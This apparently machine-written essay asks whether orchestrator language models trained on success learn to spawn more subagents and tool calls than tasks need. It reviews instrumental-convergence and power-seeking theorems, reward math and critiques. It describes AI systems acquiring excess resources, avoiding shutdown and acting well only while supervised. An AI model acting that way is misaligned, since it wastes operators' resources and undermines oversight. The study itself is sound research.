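# Subagent spawning and tool spending by trained orchestrators as a test of instrumental resource acquisition

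## Orchestrators, their resources and what counts as spending more than a task needs

An orchestrator is a language model that divides a task, delegates parts of it to other model instances, calls tools and assembles the answer. The instances it starts are called subagents. Each subagent works on one part of the task in its own context, which contains its instructions and the material it gathers, but not the rest of the job. Developers use these systems for work such as web research and programming, and the teams can be large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

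An orchestrator has to use resources to do its work. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including resources. If that holds for orchestrators, one trained only to succeed might learn to take more computing power, subagents and tool calls than its tasks need.

Orchestrators are well suited to testing for instrumental resource acquisition because starting a subagent and calling a tool are discrete actions that the surrounding software can log. Zhang's survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) represents a whole run as a graph of events (spawns, messages, tool calls, returned summaries and the merging of results). Anyone with such a log can count the subagents and work out roughly what they cost. The totals can be large. Carlini, in *Building a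 C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, reports nearly 2,000 sessions and 20,000 dollars in fees for a project with 16 agents.

No study seems to have been designed to test the prediction. The evidence comes from papers on improving performance, which report resource use alongside accuracy. These papers rarely include the comparison that would distinguish useful subagents from idle ones, and researchers promoting a method have some reason to choose the measure of resource use that favors it.

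### How an orchestrator handles a short research task

Suppose a user asks which of ten European cities charge cars to enter the centre, and how much. The orchestrator can issue one delegation call with ten briefs, one for each city, so that its context doesn't fill with search results as it would if it looked up the cities itself, one after another. In the system presented in *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a brief contains a bounded objective, the relevant evidence so far and the constraints still open. Ten subagents then run at the same time. Each one searches, opens pages and, after perhaps eight steps, sends back only a report with its findings, citations and remaining uncertainties. The orchestrator reads the ten reports, perhaps starts another subagent where two sources disagree about a price, and writes the answer.

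Wu and colleagues add two checks, one on each report before it returns and one on the final answer. The same model performs both checks in a different role. A report that fails goes back to its subagent for more research or revision, so one delegated city can take well over eight steps without any new decision by the orchestrator.

Designs differ in what the orchestrator can do itself. In *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), it has only two actions, delegate and finish, so it never opens a web page or a file itself. Each delegation specifies an instruction, a context, a set of tools and the model that will do the work. The orchestrator of Wu and colleagues can also use tools directly. In *AORCHESTRA*, any task that requires a tool requires at least one subagent, so using just one for such a task is not a sign of excess.

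### What it can spend, and who sets the limits

Besides subagents, an orchestrator can use up tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), tool calls, time and money. It can also assign a strong, expensive model to a subtask that a cheaper one could handle. Using less of one resource can mean using more of another. Ten subagents working in parallel save time but use more tokens, because each has to read its own brief and write its own report. Zhang gives a rough formula for the cost of a run, which multiplies each subagent's tokens by the cost of a token and its tool calls by the delay of a call, adds these up across all subagents, and then adds the orchestrator's own overhead.

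People set most of the limits on what an orchestrator can use. The allowance is how many subagents, tool calls and tokens, or how much money, the operator lets the system use on a task. Developers shape it through the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and determines which actions are available. Some controls are coarse, such as the five effort levels described in Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*. These regulate how much the model thinks and how many tokens it uses, and they also change how many tools it calls.

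Hardware also limits what an orchestrator can use. Before Martin and colleagues gave every agent its own virtual machine, they tried teams of 100 agents on a shared one, and more than half of those runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk or processor capacity ran out. In the Fermat run, the experimenters, not the model, set the team size at one lead and 999 helpers. The harness also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going. A long run under those conditions is weak evidence of what the model would have used if left alone.

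### Training on success

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in better-rewarded attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the attempt solved the task, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ruan and colleagues write the more general goal as success minus a weight times cost, so an outcome reward is the case where the weight is zero. Wu and colleagues give the whole team an outcome reward, with no bonus for delegating, finishing in fewer steps or working in parallel.

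A reward of 1 means little until one knows how hard the task was. Many developers therefore have the model attempt each task several times and compare the attempts with one another. The resulting training signal is the group-relative advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts at the question about city charges are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the decisions in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

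This calculation doesn't include the resources an attempt uses. If one correct attempt used three subagents and the other used thirty, both get an advantage of 1.7. The advantage also applies to the whole attempt, so training reinforces a pointless spawn in a successful attempt as much as a decisive one. If all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the reward gives no signal from that group, even if some attempts used ten times the resources of others.

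### Total work and critical steps

Two counts of steps recur in the literature, and they can give opposite impressions of the same run. Total work is all the steps that the orchestrator and every subagent take, added together. Wu and colleagues call it the sequential-equivalent cost, because it is the number of steps the run would take if nothing happened in parallel. Critical steps are the orchestrator's steps plus, for each group of subagents that run in parallel, the steps of the longest-running one. With *M* for the orchestrator's steps and *N* for the steps of subagent *i* in group *g*:

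$$\text{total work} = M + \sum_{g} \sum_{i} N_{g,i}$$

$$\text{critical steps} = M + \sum_{g} \max_{i} N_{g,i}$$

In the city example, the orchestrator takes one step, the delegation call, and ten parallel subagents take eight steps each. Total work is 1 + 80 = 81 steps, and critical steps are 1 + 8 = 9. If the orchestrator starts ninety more eight-step subagents in the same call, all repeating searches that the first ten already cover, total work rises to 801 steps while critical steps stay at 9.

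Some papers also report speedup, which is total work divided by critical steps. In the example, the ninety useless subagents raise it from 9 to 89. Wu and colleagues warn that redundant subagents can inflate this ratio, so they report it alongside accuracy, critical steps and total tokens.

The choice between the two counts also matters in training. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, defines critical steps and constrains training by them instead of by total steps. It argues that extra subtasks bring little benefit under this measure unless they shorten the longest branch. That is correct, but they bring no penalty either, so a limit on critical steps discourages long chains of work but not running many subtasks in parallel.

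Neither count measures what a run costs. A step may be a search that costs a fraction of a cent or a computation that runs for an hour, and two runs with equal total work can use very different numbers of tokens.

### Three measures of need

In its prompting guide, Anthropic lists sessions that "start more subagents than the task needs" among the things developers may observe with the model. Identifying such sessions requires a standard for what a task needs. Overspending here means using resources that could have been left out without lowering the chance of success. There are at least three ways to measure this, and each gives wrong results in some cases.

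When the same task is run many times, the successful run that used the fewest resources can understate what the task needs, because it may have succeeded by luck. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in twenty attempts when working alone, and nineteen times in twenty with five subagents. The successful run with the fewest resources would use no subagents, yet an orchestrator that never delegated would almost always fail. The estimate also keeps falling as more runs are collected, since a larger sample contains luckier successes. A fairer estimate is the least that any policy can use while reaching a given success rate, but measuring a policy rather than a single run takes far more data.

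A more direct approach is to remove a subagent and measure how much the success rate falls. This can mislead when subagents are redundant. If two subagents confirm the same price, removing either one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary even though removing both would make the answer worse. A second difficulty, which Zhang describes, is that ordinary runs do not show how much a spawn contributed, because the log does not record what would have happened without it. Comparing runs that spawned subagents with runs that did not does not solve this, because an orchestrator may well delegate more on hard tasks, and its subagents would then seem to cause failure. The experimenter has to return to the same point in the run, block the spawn and continue, many times over, which takes a lot of compute when runs are large.

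The remaining measure is the gain in success from one more subagent, or one more unit of any other resource. It matches how economists think about spending and requires only success rates at different levels of use. But small gains are hard to distinguish from zero. At a success rate near 80 per cent, a difference of one percentage point reaches two standard errors only after roughly 13,000 runs at each level. Gains can also come all at once. If a grader accepts only a complete answer for all ten cities and each subagent can cover one, the first nine subagents add nothing to the success rate and the tenth adds the entire gain. Even when the gain is measured well, whether it justified the extra resources depends on how much the user values a correct answer.

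Published figures mostly permit only a crude form of this last measure. For example, Anthropic reports that raising its effort level from medium to high improved scores on most of the evaluations it tracks, while the next step up improved scores on its internal coding evaluations only slightly and used many more tokens. Comparisons that remove subagents are rarer. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that across several business deployments, a single agent with written instructions for specialised work often produced better results than designs with subagents, frequently at lower cost and with less delay. Those subagents were unnecessary by any of the three measures. But human designers had added them, often one for each department of the firm, so the result is not evidence of what a trained orchestrator would do.

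### What developers disclose about trained delegation

The prediction concerns orchestrators that learned to delegate through training, and developers seldom say whether theirs did. Zhang reviewed the public material on three large systems up to 4 May 2026. Kimi's developers disclose that they trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning and, for part of the training, also rewarded it for starting subagents. The public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both programming systems that can run agents in parallel, describes how the products work but does not disclose whether coordination between agents was a training target.

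Kimi K2.5 is also useful evidence because its developers froze the subagents and trained only the orchestrator, so a change in how many subagents it started would reflect what the orchestrator had learned. They began with small subagents and later moved to larger ones, which makes this inference somewhat less certain. Zhang cites runs of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for this model. Zhang also cites up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6, but treats those figures as a description of the product, not as evidence about training.

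If Claude Code starts a dozen subagents for a small job, an outsider still cannot tell from the newer documents whether reinforcement learning, the system prompt or the harness is responsible. In November 2026 Wu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Ant Group, published a full recipe for training an orchestrator and its subagents together on an outcome reward. OpenAI states that it trained GPT-6 Astra to complete tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries. This statement covers efficiency rather than delegation, and such training makes the model a poor test of what training on success alone would produce. Martin and colleagues say they prompted the lead agent to split the problem and assign the parts, which accounts for delegation in that run whether or not training had encouraged it. Anthropic has advertised a job whose sample projects include new subagent architectures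 and the finetuning of Claude, but an advertisement does not show what went into a released model.

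## The view that training on success should produce over-acquisition

The idea that an AI system might take more than its task needs is older than language models. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have "drives", which are tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently.

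Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would help it run its algorithms, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it develops the subgoals of getting both. It might break into computers to do this, because its goal does not penalize breaking in. Similarly, an outcome reward does not penalize extra subagents.

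Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual form, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue means that serve a wide range of goals. Bostrom found the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests a psychological pull. People don't have a drive to file tax returns, for example, although filing them serves most of their goals. On this reading, the thesis applies to an orchestrator, even one that doesn't crave computing power, if more computing power makes success more likely and training has made the orchestrator responsive to that.

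The case in Bostrom's paper closest to an orchestrator is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected value. Bostrom assumes here that the agent gives up nothing relevant to acquire the resources. When agents must give up a lot, Bostrom expects that they may often find acquisition not worthwhile, so the original argument doesn't predict unlimited acquisition regardless of what the agent must give up.

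Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a simple mathematical model of this. The world consists of separate regions, the agent cares about the final state of some of them, and its resources determine which actions it can take. Extra resources only add options, so they can't make the best available result worse. If the agent is indifferent to a region and can extract resources there without using any from elsewhere, at least one optimal strategy extracts them. If those resources also allow a better result than the agent could get without them, every optimal strategy extracts something from that region. This still holds when the agent cares a little about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there.

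The difference between "at least one" and "every" matters for orchestrators. If five subagents are certain to solve a task and a sixth is free, starting the sixth is neither better nor worse under the model. The model clearly predicts acquisition only where more resources improve the result. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also assume a more or less omniscient agent, and they say their model can't be used to predict when an agent with limited abilities would start behaving this way.

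### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what optimal behaviour looks like across many goals. They used a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. They assumed that there are finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in and its policy is optimal for its reward function.

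They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, where the average runs over many possible reward functions *R*:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *V\** is the total reward the best policy can collect starting from *s*, and the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't control. The fraction in front keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

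Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If the agent can reach any of ten states within one step and remain there, the power is 10/11.

Suppose action *a* leaves open all the options that action *b* does, once the states are relabelled, and possibly more. Under some further conditions on the environment, the theorem shows that *a* is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if you take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards, at least as many of the resulting versions favour *a* as favour *b*. For example, in a small version of Pac-Man, the player can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple. There are six ways to assign the values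 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death is best in two of them and survival in four. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising their average reward over the long run would tend to avoid being shut down, since shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave.

That does not prove that agents accumulate resources, which the paper only conjectures for agents that value later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. Turner and colleagues also point out that designers don't pick reward functions at random, and they describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most goals. An orchestrator's reward also usually arrives with its answer, when the run ends, so options that would remain open afterward are worth nothing to it unless training somehow links one task to the next.

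### From optimal policies to trained ones

No trained language model has an optimal policy, so the theorem as it stands doesn't cover any real orchestrator. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property called retargetability. A decision procedure has an adjustable input, such as a reward function. Suppose that whenever an input leads to outcome set *A*, there are *n* ways to shuffle it so that it leads to set *B* instead, and that these shuffles never produce the same input twice. Then among the shuffled versions of any input, at least *n* times as many lead to *B* as to *A*.

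In simple cases like Pac-Man, a procedure that picks an outcome at random also satisfies the condition, because more of the outcomes involve survival. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on intelligence or goals. This makes it very general, but "tends to seek power" can then describe behaviour that isn't aimed at gaining power.

The discussion of learning bears most on orchestrators. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early deep-learning method called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so rewards placed outside that room can't affect what it does. Go-Explore, a later method that explores much better, can probably be steered to almost any part of the level. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and so more prone to the tendency they describe. An orchestrator that never tries delegation during training has the same problem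 as DQN, because it never receives the rewards that only subagents could earn. So even on this view, over-acquisition should appear only after the orchestrator has learned that subagents help.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argued from optimal to learned behaviour in a different way. They defined the training-compatible goal set as all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, agents are rewarded for reaching a coin at the end of each level, so the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When experimenters move the coin, the agent ignores it and runs to the end.

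They then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on and reach *n* states that it can visit repeatedly. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for one of those states makes the agent prefer to carry on, because it can now collect the larger reward repeatedly. The swap doesn't change the rewards the agent received in training, so the new goal is still compatible with them. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has *n* counterparts that don't, so *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown, or nine in ten when there are nine such states.

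A similar argument can be made about an orchestrator. If its best policy in training always used the full allowance, two goals would fit its behaviour equally well: solving the present task, and solving it while controlling as many subagents as possible. The two goals would lead to different behaviour only in a new situation, such as one where the orchestrator could obtain more subagents than the task could use. But Krakovna and Kramar's result is about shutdown, and it assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from those compatible with the agent's training behaviour, and that the new situation never leads back to any state seen in training. The last assumption fits orchestrators poorly, since a deployed orchestrator spends most of its time on tasks much like the ones it trained on.

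Philosophers dispute how much this establishes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems support a version of the instrumental convergence thesis strong enough to justify the conclusions people draw from it about existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is limited in what it predicts.

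### How many subagents to start

The theorems don't give a number of subagents, but a small model does. Suppose an orchestrator gives the same question to *n* subagents, each of which finds the answer with probability *q*, independently of the others. Suppose also that the orchestrator recognises a correct answer whenever one comes back. It fails only if all *n* subagents fail, so

$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - (1-q)^{n}$$

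The chance of success rises with every added subagent, so if the reward depends only on success, the best *n* is the largest number the operator allows. The *n*th subagent adds *q*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1) to the chance of success. If the reward also includes a penalty *c* for each subagent, adding another raises the expected reward only while this gain exceeds *c*. The table uses *q* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.01, one hundredth of the reward for a correct answer.

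| Subagents | Chance of success | Gain from the last one | Success minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.290 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 0.072 | 0.782 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.012 | 0.872 |
| 11 | 0.980 | 0.008 | 0.870 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.0003 | 0.799 |
| 100 | almost 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With a penalty of 0.01 per subagent, the best number of subagents is 10. With no penalty and a cap of 100, the best number is 100, although the last ninety add less than three percentage points to the chance of success. Reducing the penalty to 0.001 raises the best number only from 10 to 16. So the model predicts a sharp difference between no penalty and even a very small one, at least when the cap is high. Training runs with a penalty can test this prediction.

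Strictly, the twentieth subagent doesn't count as overspending, because leaving it out would lower the chance of success by 0.0003, but a user paying for it would still call it excessive.

Real subagents' failures are correlated. The subagents are often copies of one model, they may use the same search engine, and a badly written brief misleads all of them. If one question in ten is beyond every subagent for such reasons, the success rate levels off at 0.9 and later subagents add less. But the success rate still never falls as *n* grows, so correlated errors weaken the incentive to use the whole allowance without reversing it.

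Adding subagents can lower the chance of success, because the orchestrator has to read their reports and choose between conflicting answers while its context fills up. Suppose each subagent independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding the right answer, and each report multiplies the orchestrator's chance of ending with that answer by 0.99. The chance of success is then about 0.79 with five subagents, 0.88 with ten and 0.82 with twenty. Ten is the best number even though subagents are free. This violates the assumption in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model that extra resources never hurt. An orchestrator can therefore stop well short of its cap for reasons unrelated to saving money.

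The model also describes repeated attempts at one question, whereas orchestrators often divide a task into parts. When they do, adding subagents can remain worthwhile at larger team sizes. If an answer must be right about ten cities and each subagent has a 0.3 chance of getting its city right, the chance of a fully correct answer is 0.75 with ten subagents per city (100 in all) and 0.99 with twenty (200 in all).

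### A weak prediction and a strong one

This view includes two predictions, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the other. The weak prediction is that an orchestrator trained on an outcome reward will spend up to its cap when spending carries no penalty and more spending still helps. This follows from the small model and requires only that training finds policies that succeed more often, not that the orchestrator has any goal beyond its task.

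The strong prediction is that an orchestrator comes to value resources across tasks. It would keep reserves for later work, try to obtain a larger allowance and resist losing what it has. This is much closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind.

The two can even imply opposite behavior on a single task. Suppose an orchestrator has 20 subagents to use on two questions, and each subagent succeeds with probability 0.3 on the first question and 0.1 on the second. Omohundro describes a "resource balance principle", under which a rational system divides its resources so that a little more would be equally valuable in every use. An orchestrator following this principle would assign seven subagents to the first question and thirteen to the second, for success rates of about 0.92 and 0.75. An orchestrator that optimizes only for the first question would use all twenty on it and have none left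 for the second. Restraint on one task is therefore compatible with the strong prediction if the orchestrator can save unused subagents for later tasks, but saving doesn't serve this purpose if the allowance resets after every task.

Reinforcement learning is the natural place to look for both. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) points out that it is the first stage after a language model's initial training that directly optimises behaviour against an objective. The strong prediction, however, requires that objective to become a goal that extends beyond single tasks. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that highly capable models will probably develop such broad goals, and that training would reinforce them. A model with broad goals would earn high rewards by behaving well while it expected supervisors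 to penalise bad behaviour.

It would count strongly against the weak prediction if an orchestrator trained for a long time on success alone, with no penalty for using subagents, settled well below its cap when extra subagents would still have raised its success rate. An experimenter would have to force the extra spawns and measure the success rate to show that they would have helped. It is not evidence against the prediction if an orchestrator stops where more subagents add nothing or their reports get in the way, or if it fails to delegate because it never discovered delegation in training. The weak prediction could also fail for large *n*, even if the argument behind it is sound, because the gains from extra subagents may be too small for training to reinforce in practice.

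Testing the strong prediction requires resources that last beyond the task. A test could give an orchestrator a task it can already finish with what it has, plus an allowance that carries over or a way to request a larger one. If capable orchestrators trained on success regularly ignored such chances, even where more resources would clearly help with later tasks, that would count against the prediction. Heavy spending within a single task is hardly evidence either way. Good behaviour during training is also weak evidence, because a model with broad goals might behave well there too. This makes the prediction hard to refute, so its defenders should be able to name a test, outside training and within the model's abilities, in which they expect the behaviour to appear.

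## The view that spending follows the reward and the training setup

On a rival account, an orchestrator's spending depends on which attempts training happened to reward, how the model behaved before training, and what the harness made easy or risky. This explains the spending without assuming a general tendency to acquire resources. On this view, an orchestrator that starts thirty subagents where three would do has learned a habit, and a different reward or harness would have produced a different one.

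This account agrees with the weak prediction that training will favour extra subagents if they clearly raise the success rate and nothing in the setup discourages them. The two views disagree about what happens when extra subagents add little or nothing, and about whether spending has a default direction.

### When every attempt succeeds

On a task where every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero, so the reward creates no pressure to use more or fewer subagents. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such tasks "zero-variance prompts".

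When some attempts fail, the reward does change the model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the size of that change for GRPO, the usual name for training on group-relative advantages. If *k* of *G* attempts succeed,

$$\text{update} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\left(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}\right)$$

Here *s̄₊* is the average adjustment that would make the successful attempts more likely, and *s̄₋* is the same for the failed ones. With eight attempts, the fraction is 0.5 for four successes, 0.33 for seven and 0 for eight. The number of subagents affects training only through the term in brackets. Training raises spending if the successful attempts used more subagents than the failed ones, and lowers it if they used fewer, even though the reward doesn't penalize spending.

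As the orchestrator improves, all eight attempts in a group succeed more often. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.95, this happens in 66 per cent of groups, and at 0.99 it happens in 92 per cent. So the reward gives the least guidance on tasks the orchestrator has mastered, which are also the tasks where thirty subagents would be most wasteful.

The best reply is that spending on easy tasks can change even when their advantage is zero, because updates from other tasks change the same model. *ToolCUA* (2026), which trains a model to operate a computer through both its graphical interface and software tools, keeps only groups that contain both successes and failures. This filter concentrates training on tasks the model has not yet mastered. If extra subagents help on those tasks, an orchestrator may learn to start many of them on every task, and the easy tasks will produce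 no updates to correct the habit. *ToolCUA* also adds a reward for short paths, on the grounds that successful agents may still take needlessly long ones.

### Prices that the reward does not state

Using a resource can reduce the chance of success even when the reward doesn't penalize its use. *CARE-PO* (2026) describes loops at the end of a run, in which a model repeats nearly the same tool call, often until the run reaches its cap on calls and ends without an answer. An outcome reward gives that run zero, so it discourages the loop without penalizing calls directly. A context limit can have a similar effect if thirty subagent reports leave the orchestrator no room to write its answer.

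Tools and subagents can also make answers worse. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained models that can crop and zoom into an image before answering a question about it. A bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool raised the number of calls, which put more of the questions the model could already answer at risk of a harmful call. Subagents can do similar damage when they return wrong reports about things the orchestrator already knew.

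Training with the same reward could produce very different team sizes depending on how the harness handles timeouts. Zhang points out that the slowest subagent holds up the whole run. Suppose each subagent has a 1 per cent chance of hanging until the time limit, and the orchestrator can't continue until all of them return. The probability that every subagent finishes in time is 0.90 with ten subagents and 0.37 with a hundred. If engineers change the harness so that the orchestrator can continue with the reports it has, this disadvantage of large teams almost disappears.

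Hidden prices seem too weak to eliminate all waste, however. *CARE-PO* examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. In 83 per cent of the runs, at least one call could have been deleted or merged with its neighbour, and 68 per cent of all calls could have been removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. These figures depend on a judge's view of which calls mattered, and the models were working alone with tools, not orchestrating. The figures also don't show why the models made the extra calls.

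*ASTRA* (2026) is a harder case for this view. It trained a tool-using agent several times with the same starting model, data and optimisation method, changing only the reward. When the reward was the share of required subtasks solved, with no penalty for calls, the number of turns grew rapidly until training collapsed. When the reward was the number of subtasks solved per call, turns fell sharply. The very long runs harmed the training process as a whole rather than specifically the attempts with the most calls, so the harm came too late to restrain them. Spending followed the reward, as this view predicts, but it also rose when the reward measured only success, which matches the weak prediction.

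### Credit for starting a subagent

To learn whether starting a subagent at some point was a good decision, one needs to compare the expected reward *R* with and without it from that same point:

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}[R \mid H_t, \text{spawn}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid H_t, \text{no spawn}]$$

*H_t* is everything that has happened in the run so far. A run takes only one of the two branches. Zhang argues, without a formal proof, that researchers can't identify this difference from ordinary training runs unless the runs cover both branches from the same point or the researchers make further assumptions.

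Group-relative training partly meets the coverage condition. All attempts at a task have the same history when the orchestrator makes its first decision, so if some attempts delegate at once and others don't, training compares the two choices. After that the histories diverge, so it should be easier to train an orchestrator on whether to delegate a certain kind of task than on whether to start a thirteenth subagent after reading twelve reports.

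The reward also mixes the spawning decision with the quality of the subagents' work. If the subagents are weak, sensible delegation often fails, so training discourages delegation that would have been worthwhile with better subagents. Zhang describes a related problem called free-riding, in which a subagent contributes almost nothing but gets equal credit under a shared reward.

Defenders of the weak prediction can reply that this is noise, not bias. A decision that raises the success rate will appear more often in successful attempts, so training can reinforce it without identifying its effect in any single run. That is correct for large effects, but noise may outweigh a gain as small as that from a twentieth subagent, and the number of subagents could then move either way by chance.

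In a survey of work up to 4 May 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop. The surveyed systems stopped when they found the answer or reached a fixed cap on steps. An outcome reward can still influence stopping indirectly, but where runs regularly end at the cap, the operator who set it has largely decided how much the orchestrator spends.

### What the model did before training

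Some training methods include a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the trained model's behaviour moves away from that of the starting model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains that when all rewards in a group are identical, this penalty is the only part of the training signal that still acts. It pulls the model back toward the starting model's behaviour, whether that was frugal or wasteful.

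For a single choice between two plans, the best policy under such a penalty has a simple form:

$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Δ is the difference in success rate between the plans, and β is the weight of the penalty. If the plans succeed equally often, training doesn't change the odds. In the small model of the previous section, ten subagents succeed with probability 0.972 and a hundred almost always succeed. Suppose the starting model chooses ten subagents in 90 per cent of runs and a hundred in the other 10 per cent. Training raises the share of hundred-subagent runs to only about 13 per cent with β = 0.1, but to about 65 per cent with β = 0.01. So an orchestrator trained with a strong KL penalty can stay well below its cap even though subagents are free and more of them would help.

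Habits from earlier training also matter when there is no penalty, because a model can learn only from what it tries. According to *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to decide when to use image tools, reinforcement learning can in principle discover new behaviour but in practice mostly sharpens what earlier fine-tuning made available. The crop-and-zoom experiments are consistent with this. Qwen3-VL, which had already learned to use the tool, called it in similar patterns across training variants, while the older Qwen2.5-VL's calling patterns varied much more.

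Alparslan and colleagues apply this idea to instrumental convergence. They suggest that training on automatically checkable answers, with a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, may narrow behaviour around the rewarded patterns instead of creating open-ended pressure to seek power. They did not vary the penalty to test this interpretation. One objection is that the starting model may already overspend. If its fine-tuning examples show large teams of subagents working on small jobs, the penalty will preserve that behaviour too.

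However, an orchestrator's habits may not carry over to a different harness. The harness also shapes what the model sees, so Zhang treats a model fine-tuned through a different harness as effectively a different policy. An orchestrator's average team size in one product is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour in another.

### Doubts about the general argument

Some philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence gives a default prediction. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes the claim that resources would be valuable to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow doesn't try to become one because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by hoarding resources. Thorstad draws the same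 distinction and adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also values fairness and the welfare of others, and so would not rob a bank even if it were safe.

For an orchestrator, there can be very little difference between "useful" and "worth pursuing", because starting another subagent takes one call and, within the allowance, harms nobody and breaks no rule. Gallow's point applies more strongly when extra subagents cause delays or fill the context, the hidden drawbacks described above.

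Gallow also asks what we should expect an agent to do if we know nothing about its desires and treat them as a random draw. In any one-off decision, the agent is then as likely to prefer option A to option B as the reverse, so it is no more likely to prefer acquiring resources than any particular alternative. Gallow does find a bias toward choices that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine others, and taking a prize ends the game. Today's prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so the agent usually waits. But Gallow argues that this isn't a bias toward resources or survival, since a dangerous option can also lead to more choices for an agent that survives it.

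The result about pairs of options still leaves room for convergence. If nine of ten equally promising plans begin by acquiring resources, each plan is as likely as any other to be the better of a pair, but there is a nine-in-ten chance that the best of the ten begins with acquisition. In an online reply to critics of a draft, Gallow said that objections should target how the argument spreads probability over possible desires, and asked what distribution the critics would use instead. An orchestrator's training at least partly answers that question. It rewarded success on particular tasks, so random desires are a poor model of the orchestrator. Gallow's result therefore doesn't refute the weak prediction, which starts from a known reward.

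*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raised five challenges to the theorems of Turner and others, and the 2026 paper develops three. One is the gap, already noted, between avoiding shutdown and accumulating resources. In another, designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. Dreamland contains more options than the alternatives, so by the theorem's own reasoning most reward functions favour entering it and staying there. A defender could answer that an intelligent agent would see all these states as much the same. Thorstad replies that we then can't predict what the agent will do by counting states. The same problem arises for the argument that most goals favour large teams, because the answer may depend on whether each team size counts as a separate outcome.

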